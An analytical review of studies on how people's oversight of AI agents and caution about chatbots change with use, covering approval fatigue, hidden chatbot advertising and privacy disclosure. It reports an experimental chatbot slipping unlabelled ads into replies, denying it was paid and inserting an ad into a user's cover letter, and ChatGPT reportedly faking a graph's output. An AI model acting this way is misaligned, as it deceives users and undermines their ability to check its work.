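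The agent may also have improved between a user's first session and their 750th. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. The agent may have been writing fewer bugs, or users may have been bringing it different work. If fewer actions were going wrong, users who checked less may have trusted the agent in proportion to its reliability. But better models probably aren't the whole explanation, because the longest turns lengthened smoothly over the autumn. If only the model's ability mattered, Anthropic would have expected sudden jumps at each new release.

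Anthropic studied its own product using data that outsiders can't inspect, and it benefits if customers believe that hands-off use is safe. It also used the findings to argue against rules that would require a human to approve every action. These are reasons to be more careful with its interpretation than with its counts.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found a similar rate of interruptions. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns and pushed back in other ways, such as by correcting it or reporting a failure, in 45.7 per cent. These users were clearly paying attention, but the figures are averages and don't show whether individuals became more or less careful.

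### How many errors get through

To tell whether users have stopped checking or only changed their method, researchers would need to know what share of the agent's errors users catch. Suppose new users, approving each step, catch 70 of every 100 errors. If experienced users catch just as many by watching and stepping in, they have found a less tedious way to check equally well, but if they catch only 40, they are checking less well. Both groups would have to be tested on the same errors, because a better agent may make fewer mistakes but leave the ones that are hardest to spot.

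Anthropic ran part of such a test for its August announcement. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, a decline much like the one in the pop-up experiments. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. And unless the vendor chose the moment at random, the people who got through 50 requests may have been those who clicked through them fastest.

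The result changes how to read the February figures, because if people who approve each step by hand miss most dangerous commands, those who turn off approval requests may be giving up little checking. The test did not include people who watch the agent and step in, so nobody knows whether they catch more of them.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, and suggests that many are clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 per cent if 97 in 100 requests were harmless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they do not agree to everything. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but wanted more independent verification of Anthropic's claims about how well its automatic check stops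 attacks.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed the same 400 people over time, which reduces the problem of selection. Each had reviewed at least ten code contributions from AI agents to open-source projects. The reviewers approved 30.1 per cent of these contributions in the first half of their observed time and 36.8 per cent in the second half. Their comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review among their earliest reviews to 0.79 among their latest. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

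Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who trusted the agents for good reasons would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. However, the agents received updates during the study, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly, so reviewers may have had less to comment on because the code had fewer faults. Reviewers may also have been overloaded, since the median time before they submitted a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

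Baumann and colleagues come closer to measuring errors that get through in real use, by scanning for security vulnerabilities in code that developers had accepted into their projects. Code from sessions where the agent wrote virtually all of it had about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code from sessions where people wrote it all themselves. Sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code grew from under 20 per cent of the total in February 2026 to over 50 per cent in recent months. The developers may have accepted these flaws because they had stopped checking, or because security flaws are hard to see even when people check.

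### Growing trust and tiredness in the laboratory

Checking can also decline within a couple of hours. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, asked 13 people at an industry research laboratory to correct any errors in plans that an AI system had made for answering questions such as how many chapters the *Harry Potter* books have on average. Participants often checked intermediate results early on, but in the second half they began to accept answers that merely looked plausible. Meanwhile, their average trust rose from 3.62 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale.

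He and colleagues call this a "trust-fatigue paradox", but the rise in trust is doubtful. Participants first rated whether information from language models is accurate, and later rated whether two editing features made appropriate changes, so they could have given both answers without changing their minds. The researchers observed that participants checked less as the session went on, but did not count how often they checked. The study lasted between 70 and 171 minutes and participants were hurrying to finish, so tiredness is enough to explain the decline. To be evidence of a hidden curriculum, the carelessness would have to persist after a night's rest.

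People who trust a chatbot more do not necessarily check it less. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of everyday chatbot users, found a correlation of 0.01 between trust and verification. The sample was too small to rule out a weak link, but some people evidently check answers from a tool they trust, perhaps out of habit or because a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Long-term users who expect errors

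Some long-term users seem to have learned to check answers, the opposite of what the hidden-curriculum argument claims. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, September 2026) reports interviews with 36 graduate students, 35 of whom used language models. It summarises the students' approach as "assume the output is wrong until checked". Thirty-one said they verified answers outside the model, and 25 described losing trust in it.

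A doctoral student relied on ChatGPT for statistical programming and rarely questioned the results. Then the student spent two hours failing to get the chatbot to do a task, and learned to do it from documentation and videos in half an hour. Shortly afterward, the student noticed that a graph stayed the same whatever data went in, because ChatGPT had inserted a function that generated the output the student wanted to see. After these two failures, the student went back to consulting documentation and programming forums first and the chatbot last.

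By then, the student had also forgotten basic skills, such as how to set up a table of data. Using AI can therefore make people less able to check its work, even if they become more willing to do so. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) provides similar evidence. It surveyed people three times and found that, on difficult problems, AI use rose from 50 to 74 per cent while confidence in verifying the results fell from 85.7 to 68.1 per cent.

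The interviews show that long use doesn't always make people credulous, but they don't show how common this caution is. Graduate students depend on accuracy more than most users, and they may describe themselves as more careful than they are. Twenty-eight of the 36 interviewed also named overreliance as a risk.

### Why code teaches caution better than personal advice

Users can learn caution from an error only if they notice it and realise that the assistant caused it. Programmers often do both within minutes, because the program crashes or a test fails. If an assistant is wrong one time in ten and a programmer notices 80 per cent of its errors, they would notice about four errors over 50 answers, with less than a 2 per cent chance of noticing none. Someone who asks the same assistant for personal advice and notices only 5 per cent of its errors would have a 78 per cent chance of noticing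 none over 50 answers. Based on what they had seen, they could reasonably decide that checking isn't worth the trouble, even though the assistant is wrong just as often.

Bad personal advice is hard to notice because people can't compare the result with what would have happened otherwise. If a chatbot tells someone to confront a friend and the friendship ends, the advice may have been wrong, or the friendship may already have been ending. The outcome may also take months to appear. Anthropic similarly says that checking an agent's work in law, medicine and finance may take as much expertise as doing it.

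Even programmers learn caution mainly about the errors they can see. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63 per cent of developers who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money wanted it to check with them when it used more than expected, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The researchers found no such link for risky commands, which can do damage that nobody notices. Hearing about incidents didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

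The interviews suggest that people often adjust one task at a time, so a programmer who has been caught out by an assistant's bad code might not become warier of its personal advice. Twenty-two of the students had stopped using language models for particular tasks but still used them for others. One stopped asking for research papers after repeatedly getting fake ones.

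## Advertising inside chatbot answers

Someone who tells a chatbot about a bad back and then asks which mattress to buy has disclosed personal information and may accept the answer without checking it. If a mattress company had paid for that answer, the company would benefit from both habits, which AI assistants allegedly teach. The user might never find out, because the sponsored mattress could still be comfortable. In an experiment, many people failed to recognise this kind of advertising. But ChatGPT keeps its ads outside its answers, and it's unclear how much more persuasive personal data makes an AI.

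### A chatbot that slipped products into its replies

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built an imitation of ChatGPT that could work product recommendations into its replies. They recruited Americans through Prolific and described the study as one about the chatbot's personality. The 179 people in the final sample had about two minutes for each of four tasks. They chose one themselves, and the other three were set tasks such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter. They then had about three minutes to ask whatever they liked. The whole session, including questionnaires, took about half an hour.

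The researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot with no ads, one with unlabelled ads, or one that put a "Sponsored" link in the corner of each reply containing an ad. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, which made six groups of about 30 people each.

A language model sorted each request into one of 576 topics and inferred a profile of the user's background, interests and personality from their messages. The program then drew one of ten products listed for the topic, and the chatbot worked it into the reply if it seemed relevant. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a diet and exercise plan and would get a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app. The auction was simulated, so no company paid.

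In the four advertising groups, 67 to 88 per cent of people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were ads. The label didn't help much. About half of those shown it said they hadn't noticed it, and only four people clicked on it.

One participant saw the learning sites Coursera and LinkedIn in the replies and assumed the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. It was reasonable to assume the recommendations were unpaid, since nearly all the participants had used ChatGPT, which had no ads at the time. The same experience made others suspicious, including one who found the advertising obvious "because most LLMs do not do that". A single session can't show which reaction would be more common if people used such a chatbot for months.

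### What people thought of the answers

People rated GPT-4o's replies as more helpful and credible when the replies contained unlabelled ads than when they contained none. Labelling the ads lowered the ratings, but they stayed above those of the ad-free version. GPT-3.5's ads were less effective, and people who saw its unlabelled ads felt more negative about the products than any other group did.

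It's odd that advertising would make an answer seem more credible, but some participants mistook the advertisers' links for references, and one thought the chatbot drew on "credible sources". The ads also made replies more specific, and a named app with a link is easier to act on than general advice to count calories. A fairer comparison group would have received unpaid recommendations with links. The groups were also small. If ratings within each group had a standard deviation of one point on the seven-point scale, a gap of less than half a point between two groups could easily be due to chance.

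Tang and Shin write that the ads influenced people's choices about products. The experiment involved no purchases, so the evidence is mostly what people said. Twenty-seven people asked the chatbot about an advertised product, which shows at least some interest. Twenty-one people planned to follow the chatbot's suggestions in real life, but they came from all the groups, including those without ads, and one only wanted to use its tips for baking bread.

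The experiment also can't show that disclosing personal information made the ads work better, because both advertising versions used people's profiles. Testing this would have required a group that saw ads chosen without personal information.

### How people reacted when they found out

The researchers didn't mention advertising until after participants had rated the chatbot. Opinions then became much more hostile, and some participants felt angry or tricked. Across all the groups, 26 people named manipulation as a drawback of advertising in chatbots, and 39 named biased answers. One participant had asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it had said no.

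In another case, the chatbot wrote an ad in the user's voice. While drafting a cover letter for a teacher, it added a passage about making classroom materials with Canva, a design program. If the teacher had sent the letter without reading it, an employer would have received an advertisement and possibly a false claim about the applicant.

These reactions are good evidence that hidden advertising meets the fourth condition for a hidden curriculum, that informed users would reject it. They may overstate how many would, because the survey asked directly about manipulation. But the researchers also excluded anyone who withdrew after learning of the deception, and those people may have been the angriest.

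About 18 people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to leave them out, far more than clicked on the label. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest letting users control advertising by typing a request, which would work only if the chatbot answered honestly. GPT-4o tended to drop the ads when users became frustrated, but GPT-3.5 often struggled to.

### Where chatbots show ads in late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI may show ads to adults on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, but not on the more expensive plans, according to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. Each ad appears below a reply, with a label. OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates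 an image.

The system that chooses ChatGPT's ads is separate from the one that generates its answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the ad system turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads, and uses a language model to interpret the chat and identify candidate ads. In February, OpenAI said it would put the most relevant ad first. Its help page now also lists advertisers' bids as a factor.

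The system always uses the current conversation to choose ads. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, memories and the ads someone has clicked on. Users can turn personalisation off, and OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Temporary chats have no ads.

ChatGPT doesn't show ads next to conversations about health or politics. This rule covers where ads appear, but OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page whether a back problem mentioned in March and saved in ChatGPT's memory could affect which ad the user sees in a chat about office chairs in May.

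Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and never see the chats. But they can supply hints about the conversations where they want their ads to appear. If a removal firm aims an ad at people who are planning a move, it can guess that anyone who clicks is planning one. OpenAI promises safeguards against very narrow targeting, which should limit such guesses.

Google shows labelled ads alongside the answers in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. In October, it extended these ads to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). The Gemini app may also get ads. Google DeepMind is hiring an engineering director to develop them, and the job listing describes matching people with ads based on several of their messages (Horne, 2026, *Google Gemini job listing details plans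 for ads based on chat context*).

Microsoft has run ads in its chatbot, now called Copilot, since 2023. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI tools to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's practice makes it harder for users to learn what their disclosures lead to, because the ad may appear in a different app days after the chat that prompted it.

The commercial ad format most similar to the experiment is one that OpenAI announced in September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Someone who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with a "Sponsored Agent", a chatbot that the advertiser pays for. 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, reports that these conversations carry a label and are separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chat. A shopper used to disinterested advice from ChatGPT must then remember that the new agent works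 for the advertiser. Researchers could test whether people remember this by giving them the same recommendation from either ChatGPT or a Sponsored Agent and comparing how many look for a second opinion in each case.

### Does personal data make an AI more persuasive?

Two well-known studies seem to disagree about how much personalization makes AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had tens of thousands of British adults discuss political issues with AI models. Giving the models information about the person had a small effect on how far people changed their minds, compared with the model's size and training. Matz and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale*, found larger effects in marketing, using short messages that ChatGPT wrote to suit people with particular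 psychological traits. An outgoing person might, for example, see a phone advertised as a way to stay in touch with friends.

The studies measured different things. It is easier to get someone to say that an ad appeals to them than to change their view on immigration, and many people have no firm opinion about which phone to buy. Format also matters. In a conversation, a model can respond to a person's objections even if it knew nothing about them beforehand, so a profile may add little. A short advertisement can't adapt this way, so a good guess about the reader can help more.

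Effects also look larger when researchers compare a well-matched message with a badly matched one instead of a generic one. Suppose people rate a generic ad 4.0 out of 7, an ad that suits their personality 4.3, and an ad that suits the opposite personality 3.7. The matched and mismatched ads differ by 0.6 points, but an advertiser who switched from the generic ad to the matched one would gain only 0.3.

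All of these results come from old models. Matz and colleagues used an early ChatGPT, Tang and colleagues used two models that OpenAI has long since replaced, and the political study used models released before 2026. The levels of persuasion they measured are therefore a poor guide to current systems. The finding that personalisation matters less than training may hold up better, but the models it tested knew fairly little about each person. An assistant with a year of someone's chats has much more information to use. Still, in the more recent five-day DeepMind experiment, people were at first less willing to take advice from a personalised chatbot than from a plain one.

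Personal data can make advertising more effective by helping companies find the right people, even if the ads are no more persuasive. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 ChatGPT users want a mattress, compared with 600 of every 1,000 who are asking about mattresses, and that an ad persuades 5 per cent of those who want one to buy it. Showing the ad to 1,000 random users would sell fewer than one mattress on average, while showing it to 1,000 who are asking about mattresses would sell about 30. If a personalised pitch raised the success rate from 5 to 5.5 per cent, it would sell only three more. In this example, nearly all of the extra sales come from using the current question, which OpenAI does whatever the user's settings.

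Early sales figures don't show how much the rest of a user's history adds to an ad's effect. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports one measurement firm's estimate that WeightWatchers spent 15.3 per cent less to win a customer through ChatGPT than through paid search. Such estimates credit sales to an ad without showing that it caused them, and this one doesn't separate ads that used memory from ads that didn't. OpenAI could measure the difference by switching memory off for a random sample of the people who allow it and comparing sales to that group with sales to the rest.

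### The companies' reply and how to test it

OpenAI defends its ads in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) by saying that they help pay for free access, are clearly labelled and don't influence answers. If all of this is true, ChatGPT's ads are very different from the hidden placements in the experiment, and most objections to those placements don't apply to them.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports advertising revenue of $1 billion a year, based on the August rate, and more than a billion weekly ChatGPT users. That is less than a dollar per user per year, though many users see no ads and the business is growing quickly. How much free access this pays for depends on the cost of serving a free user.

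People on the Free plan can also refuse ads, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. As with a supermarket's loyalty price, it is unclear whether OpenAI is giving extra access to people who accept ads or has taken some away from those who refuse. Comparing both options with the limits free users had before February would help to answer this, although OpenAI might have changed those limits even without ads.

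Outsiders can test whether ads influence answers. They could ask ChatGPT for mattress recommendations many times before and after a brand starts advertising, and count how often it names the brand. About 2,000 answers from each period would usually be enough to detect a rise from 12 to 15 per cent in the share that name the brand. They should also track rivals that don't advertise, because a new model or a good review could also change the answers. Some test accounts would need long chat histories, in case any influence depends on what ChatGPT knows about the user.

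An audit of this kind could miss a company gradually training its model to steer conversations towards what advertisers sell. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes regular independent audits and a strict separation between the staff who optimise advertising and those who work on the model's alignment. Checking that separation would require access to the company's records.

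OpenAI reported in March that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them. The low dismissal rate could mean that users don't mind the ads or that they don't notice them. To find out, OpenAI could show a random sample of users their own recent conversations and ask which parts an advertiser had paid for. Repeating the test with the same people after six months would show whether they had become better at recognising ads or had stopped noticing the ad labels.

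## How growing used to store tracking differs from growing used to a conversational partner

Stores and AI assistants both collect personal information and give people something in return. Stores collect most of it in the background, so people who stop minding have grown used to something they hardly notice. A chatbot user decides what to say in every message, and often gets a better answer by saying more. The chatbot also gives advice, which a loyalty card does not. These two differences matter most, because people could tell a chatbot more and more without becoming less cautious, and only the chatbot gives them much opportunity to learn to defer to its advice. Smart speakers, such as Amazon's Echo, fall in between on most points.

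| | Store tracking | Smart speaker | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people give | Traces of purchases and movements | Short commands and the sound of their voice | Accounts of their lives in their own words |
| Their part in it | Mostly passive | They speak, but the microphone can also pick up other people | They type, speak or upload files |
| What they get | Discounts | Music, timers, quick facts | Answers that often improve with detail |
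| Reply and memory | Coupons based on past purchases | Brief replies to commands | A reply to every message, often drawing on earlier chats |
| Who collects, advises and sells | The store collects and sells | Amazon can do all three | The chatbot company collects and advises, and may sell ads |
| How mistakes come to light | An irrelevant coupon | A misheard command, at once | Broken code quickly, bad personal advice rarely |
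| Cost of leaving | Lost discounts | Small for most people | Lost chat history and memory |

In all three cases, people seldom find out if someone misuses their data.

### Why people might tell a chatbot more

A shopper hands over a card on the hundredth visit much as on the first, but a chatbot user can say more each time and has a reason to. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to sleep better and gets general tips. He adds that he works nights and has a new baby, and the next answer fits his schedule. He will probably mention such things sooner next time. Psychologists call this reinforcement, which means that a behaviour becomes more frequent because of what follows it. He may be as worried about privacy as before, but he has learned, correctly, that sharing personal details gets him more useful answers.

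A simple model of this kind of learning is

new expectation = old expectation + α × (result − old expectation)

where α is the share of each surprise that a person takes on board. Suppose the man expects any answer to be worth 4 out of 10, detailed questions in fact get answers worth 7, and α is 0.2. After five detailed questions, he expects about 6. If the chatbot then started ignoring his details and gave answers worth 4 again, his expectation would fall to about 4.7 after another five, and he would have little reason to go on giving them.

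If a chatbot stopped using personal details, people who share them to get better answers would have a reason to stop, but people whose caution had faded would not. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of regular users a chatbot that ignores personal details. If those users soon disclosed less, the better answers had been sustaining their disclosure. If they carried on as before, habit or habituation would be more likely, and a privacy reminder in an unfamiliar form could help distinguish the two.

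People may also open up because they are building a relationship with a chatbot that seems to know them. Both this explanation and reinforcement fit the effect of memory in the five-day experiment better than habituation does.

Stores also reward disclosure, but shoppers rarely know what earned them a deal. In his 2016 essay, Turow predicted that shoppers would learn that winning a merchant's favour "means opening spigots to their personal information".

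If users share more mainly because better answers reinforce the habit, the hidden-curriculum complaint is weaker in one respect, since few informed users would object to learning that detail improves answers. They might still object that they learn the benefits from experience but not the risks.

### Learning to defer requires an adviser

Store tracking gives shoppers few answers to accept, so they learn little deference from it. A store that sends them a coupon for one brand of coffee may influence what they buy, but it doesn't claim that the coffee is the best one for them, and they know the store wants to sell it.

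A smart speaker usually answers a question with a single reply. Borchers (2022), in a review of Turow's book *The Voice Catchers* (2021), describes this as a problem for advertisers, because a page of search results can show several paid and unpaid links at once, while a speaker has to read results out one after another. It's also a problem for listeners, who have fewer alternatives to compare. A wrong answer about tomorrow's weather usually does little harm, and the listener will find out by tomorrow. But people ask chatbots about medicines and divorces, and the explanation that comes with the single answer makes it more convincing.

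It also matters whether the adviser has something to sell. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) points out that Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, carries ads. One company holds the customer's purchase history, gives the advice, sells the product and sells advertising space beside it. People who use Rufus can at least see that a shop runs it. Someone who asks a general assistant about mattresses has less reason to expect a sales pitch, and many participants in the experiment by Tang and colleagues did not recognise ads inside a chatbot's replies. Conversely, according to Schneier on Security, many ChatGPT users already believed in January 2026 that they were seeing paid recommendations, although OpenAI had not yet started testing ads.

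### Smart speakers and the plan Turow expected

In *The Voice Catchers*, Turow extended his argument from shops to voice assistants. He read more than 1,000 articles and dozens of patents, and interviewed 43 people who worked in or around the industry. In *Shhhh, They're Listening*, Turow (2021) expected companies to sell the devices cheaply, wait until people relied on them, and then begin profiling people by the sound of their voices. In one Amazon patent, a device detects from a woman's voice that she has a cold, offers her a recipe for chicken soup and then tries to sell her cough drops. Turow thought Google and Facebook had grown in a similar way, settling on personalised ads only after people felt unable to leave.

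Borchers lists habituation among the corporate strategies that Turow describes, but uses the word to mean making the devices a vital part of daily life, which is closer to habit and dependence than to a weakening response. Turow also had the weakening response in mind when he told Scott (2021), in *Smart devices are listening to more than our words*, that "we can get used to almost anything", and that using the devices every day would make giving companies data seem more natural. Turow himself was still uneasy about the several speakers he kept at home for his research, and said he would probably turn them off if they began to profile him more.

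Smart speakers are a useful test of whether familiarity leads to disclosure, because so many people have lived with one. *Voice Assistants in Private Homes* (Habscheid, Hector and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 press report that most conversations with Amazon's Alexa were trivial requests, such as for music or the weather, from which Amazon could earn little. Alexa had been on sale for years by then, so if getting used to a listening device were enough to make people confide in it, we would expect more of them to have done so. A speaker of that generation could do nothing useful with a confession, so its owners had no reason to make one. This suggests that usefulness affects disclosure more than familiarity does. It doesn't show that people stayed wary of the microphone, because someone can get used to being overheard without telling the device anything personal.

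Turow's predictions about voice profiling also drew doubts. Kang (2021) objects that much of the book concerns imagined dangers, and quotes a patent attorney who told Turow that companies sometimes patent devices they will never make, so that nobody else can. Borchers also found some of the scenarios far-fetched, but remembered thinking the same about an earlier book by Turow, much of which had since come true. When Scott's producer told Alexa that she could use some cough drops, it first recited an encyclopedia's definition of a throat lozenge. But marketing executives told Turow in 2021 that they expected voice profiling to be part of how they dealt with customers within about a decade, so it is too early to say that they were wrong.

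Chatbots have followed part of the sequence without any voice profiling. OpenAI released ChatGPT for free in November 2022 and began testing ads in February 2026, when hundreds of millions of people were already using it. Christakis reports in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said there were "no plans whatsoever" for ads in Gemini. The company has since sought a director to develop them. This doesn't prove that the companies planned to wait until people were dependent. They may have turned to ads because chatbots are expensive to run.

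Turow's essay also reports a specialist's concern that marketers would draw dubious conclusions about people's emotions from their voices. A chatbot company has much less need to guess, because a user who feels depressed may say so.

### Why speaker owners call their devices harmless

For a chapter of the book by Habscheid and colleagues, David Waldecker, Alexander Martin and Dagmar Hoffmann interviewed 19 smart speaker users in 12 households. They interviewed nine of the users twice, first when the speaker was new and again a few months later. The researchers describe four attitudes to data collection and count them all as forms of fatalism. Some people were resigned, such as a woman who said that "the train has already left the station". Some were cynical about the companies' motives, while others trusted one company, usually Apple, to look after their data. The fourth attitude, "pragmatic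 fatalism", means deciding not to think about data collection.

People with this last attitude had five reasons for considering the speaker harmless:

1. They gave it only trivial commands.
2. It misunderstood them so often that it could hardly be learning much.
3. They could imagine nothing worse than personalised ads.
4. They could easily do without it.
5. Their lives were too boring to interest anyone.

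The first two reasons are much less convincing for a chatbot, which can follow a long story about a marriage, and the fourth no longer applies to people who depend on a chatbot for work. If people disclosed mainly because they thought a device was harmless, they should be more guarded with a chatbot than with a speaker, but they appear to tell chatbots far more. Although speaker owners and chatbot users may be different kinds of people, this is another sign that the benefits matter more than whether the device seems harmless.

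One of the interviewees, a teacher whom the researchers call Samuel, comes closest to the change Turow predicted. He was wary of having a speaker in his shared kitchen and uneasy when he saw his girlfriend's children using one. Then he saw how much they enjoyed it, and reflected that his phone already had a microphone. Within a few months of the first interview, he had bought a second speaker for his own room. The researchers argue that people change their minds by talking to others and watching them use the devices without obvious harm, not simply through slow habituation. Samuel's comparison with his phone also gave him an argument for his new view, whether or not it was a good one.

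His argument bears on the fifth condition for a hidden curriculum, that the lesson carries over to other settings. He and several others accepted the speaker partly because their phones and other online services already collected so much. A sense that resistance is pointless may therefore spread from one product to the next, and users could give chatbots personal data because of resignation they learned elsewhere. But the interviewees may have wanted a speaker first and justified it afterwards.

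The interviews also complicate the idea that people are resigned because they have no choice. Most owners regarded the speaker as a toy or a luxury and could easily have done without it, but some still spoke as if they had no say. Leaving a chatbot is harder, because someone whose assistant has two years of their medical history in its memory must explain everything again elsewhere.

### How chatbots differ from search engines

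Search engines are in some ways a better comparison than shops, since people type into both. Christakis accepts that search companies, like chatbot companies, store what people type on their own servers and may use it for advertising. However, he identifies five differences:

1. Chatbot users give long, connected accounts, while people searching type a few words.
2. A chatbot's conversational manner invites them to continue.
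3. The company keeps a record of feelings and reasoning, which it can use in more ways.
4. It may train models that could repeat what someone said.
5. Staff who review a conversation see much more than its topic.

In his example, someone searches for "symptoms headache nausea". The same person might tell a chatbot that the headaches have lasted three weeks, that he is terrified, that he hasn't told his wife because her mother is ill, and that he can't afford a specialist until next month.

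Only the first two differences could help explain how people learn to disclose, because users can't see storage, training or human review. Those three affect how much harm a disclosure might do. Christakis also overstates the contrast by calling it a difference in kind. A year of searches about headaches, then clinics, then personal loans reveals much of the same information, and search companies have long had such records. The main things missing from the searches are the man's reasons and fears, which a chatbot is good at drawing out.

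As Christakis acknowledges, the two products are merging, which creates an opportunity to test his second point. Google could randomly assign users to ordinary search or its conversational AI Mode and compare how much they reveal when they ask about the same subject. If the AI Mode group revealed more from the first day, the interface alone would explain the difference. If the gap widened over several months, people would seem to be learning from use.

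### Deception that nobody notices

Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, offer another account of what happens in conversation, using the media scholar Simone Natale's term "banal deception". *Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (2026) explains the term with the human voices of Alexa and Siri. Nobody intends a fraud, and users know they aren't talking to a woman, but they go along with the pretence because it makes the device easy to use. *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024) adds that this kind of deception comes from the setting, which designers can arrange to exploit people's biases, and doesn't depend on anything the AI intends.

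Narwane and colleagues argue that chatbots are so easy to use that people overlook the machine behind the conversation. Users add to the illusion by expecting from chatbots what they expect from other people. A regulator can find a hidden "reject" button in a screenshot, but the effects of friendly conversation may build up over months. The researchers therefore want audits to follow long series of interactions.

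A store that installs beacons conceals its data collection, whereas a chatbot user knows that the message goes somewhere. But a chatbot's sympathetic reply can suggest a listener who will keep a secret. Turow warned Akst in *Can our devices learn about our state of mind* that voice assistants are "not our friends no matter how friendly they sound".

But this is a position paper with no new data. Its main example is a lawsuit in which the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT gradually became his main companion and discouraged him from seeking help. One disputed case can't show how often dependence develops. The case also makes it uncomfortable to say that users take part in their own deception, and the researchers acknowledge that children are less able to resist.

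"Deception" may also be the wrong word for a pretence that people see through. Theatre audiences aren't deceived when they cry. The word fits better if a chatbot's warm manner leads people to believe something false, such as that no employee can read the chat. Researchers could test whether it does by giving one group a warm chatbot and another a plain one for a month, and asking both groups before and after who they think can see their messages.

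### The case against the comparison with shops

A defender of chatbots could say that the comparison with store tracking is unfair. Stores often track people without their knowledge, whereas chatbot users choose every word they type and can usually reread what they wrote. They also get real help, and can often judge whether it was worth having. A woman who describes her symptoms and learns what to ask her doctor understands that exchange much better than a shopper understands what happened when a beacon detected her phone. On this view, using a chatbot is like consulting a pharmacist, and nobody says that pharmacists train their customers to give up personal data.

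Critics can reply that users can reread their conversations but can't see what the company infers from them or how long it keeps them. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about nausea, decaffeinated coffee and parental leave over the course of a month. The word "pregnant" appears in none of the three conversations, but a company could infer that she is pregnant as easily as Target inferred pregnancy from purchases of unscented lotion. Turow told Akst that nobody can give informed consent to voice profiling, because people don't know what conclusions they are consenting to. The same is true of conclusions drawn from text.

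Smart speakers show that letting people see their data only partly solves this problem. Amazon and Google let owners play back and delete recordings of their commands. Some of the people Waldecker and colleagues interviewed thought this was pointless because they assumed the companies kept secret copies. They had no evidence of this, but they couldn't check it by looking at the recordings.

Christakis points out that the voice modes of several chatbots can capture hesitation, stress and the conversation of other people in the room. He expects people to reveal more when they speak than when they type, because speaking is faster and harder to edit, but he found little research comparing the two. Someone who uses a voice mode is talking to the company's product while also being observed by it, much as a store observes a shopper.

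The critics' reply shows that users are too poorly informed to be knowingly accepting the whole bargain. It doesn't show that they have become less cautious, because someone can misjudge what a company infers about them as badly on the first day as after a year. The comparison with shops is therefore more useful for understanding the hidden consequences of disclosure than for understanding how people come to disclose.

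A new warning could restore caution that has faded, but if people disclose because detail gets them better answers, heeding the warning would mean accepting worse help, and many will ignore it. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, in which the company would not train on conversations or use them for ads, would delete them quickly by default, and would let staff read them only in exceptional cases. Unlike today's temporary chats, it could still keep what someone had said for later use, in a separate store that the user controls. He cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests on servers designed to keep no user data, as a sign that this is technically possible.

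Such a mode would make disclosure less harmful while keeping its benefit, which fits an explanation based on reinforcement. It would probably also lead people to disclose more, so a company that broke its promises would do more damage. People who got used to confiding in that mode might start confiding in ordinary chats too, so a trial should measure what they disclose in both settings.
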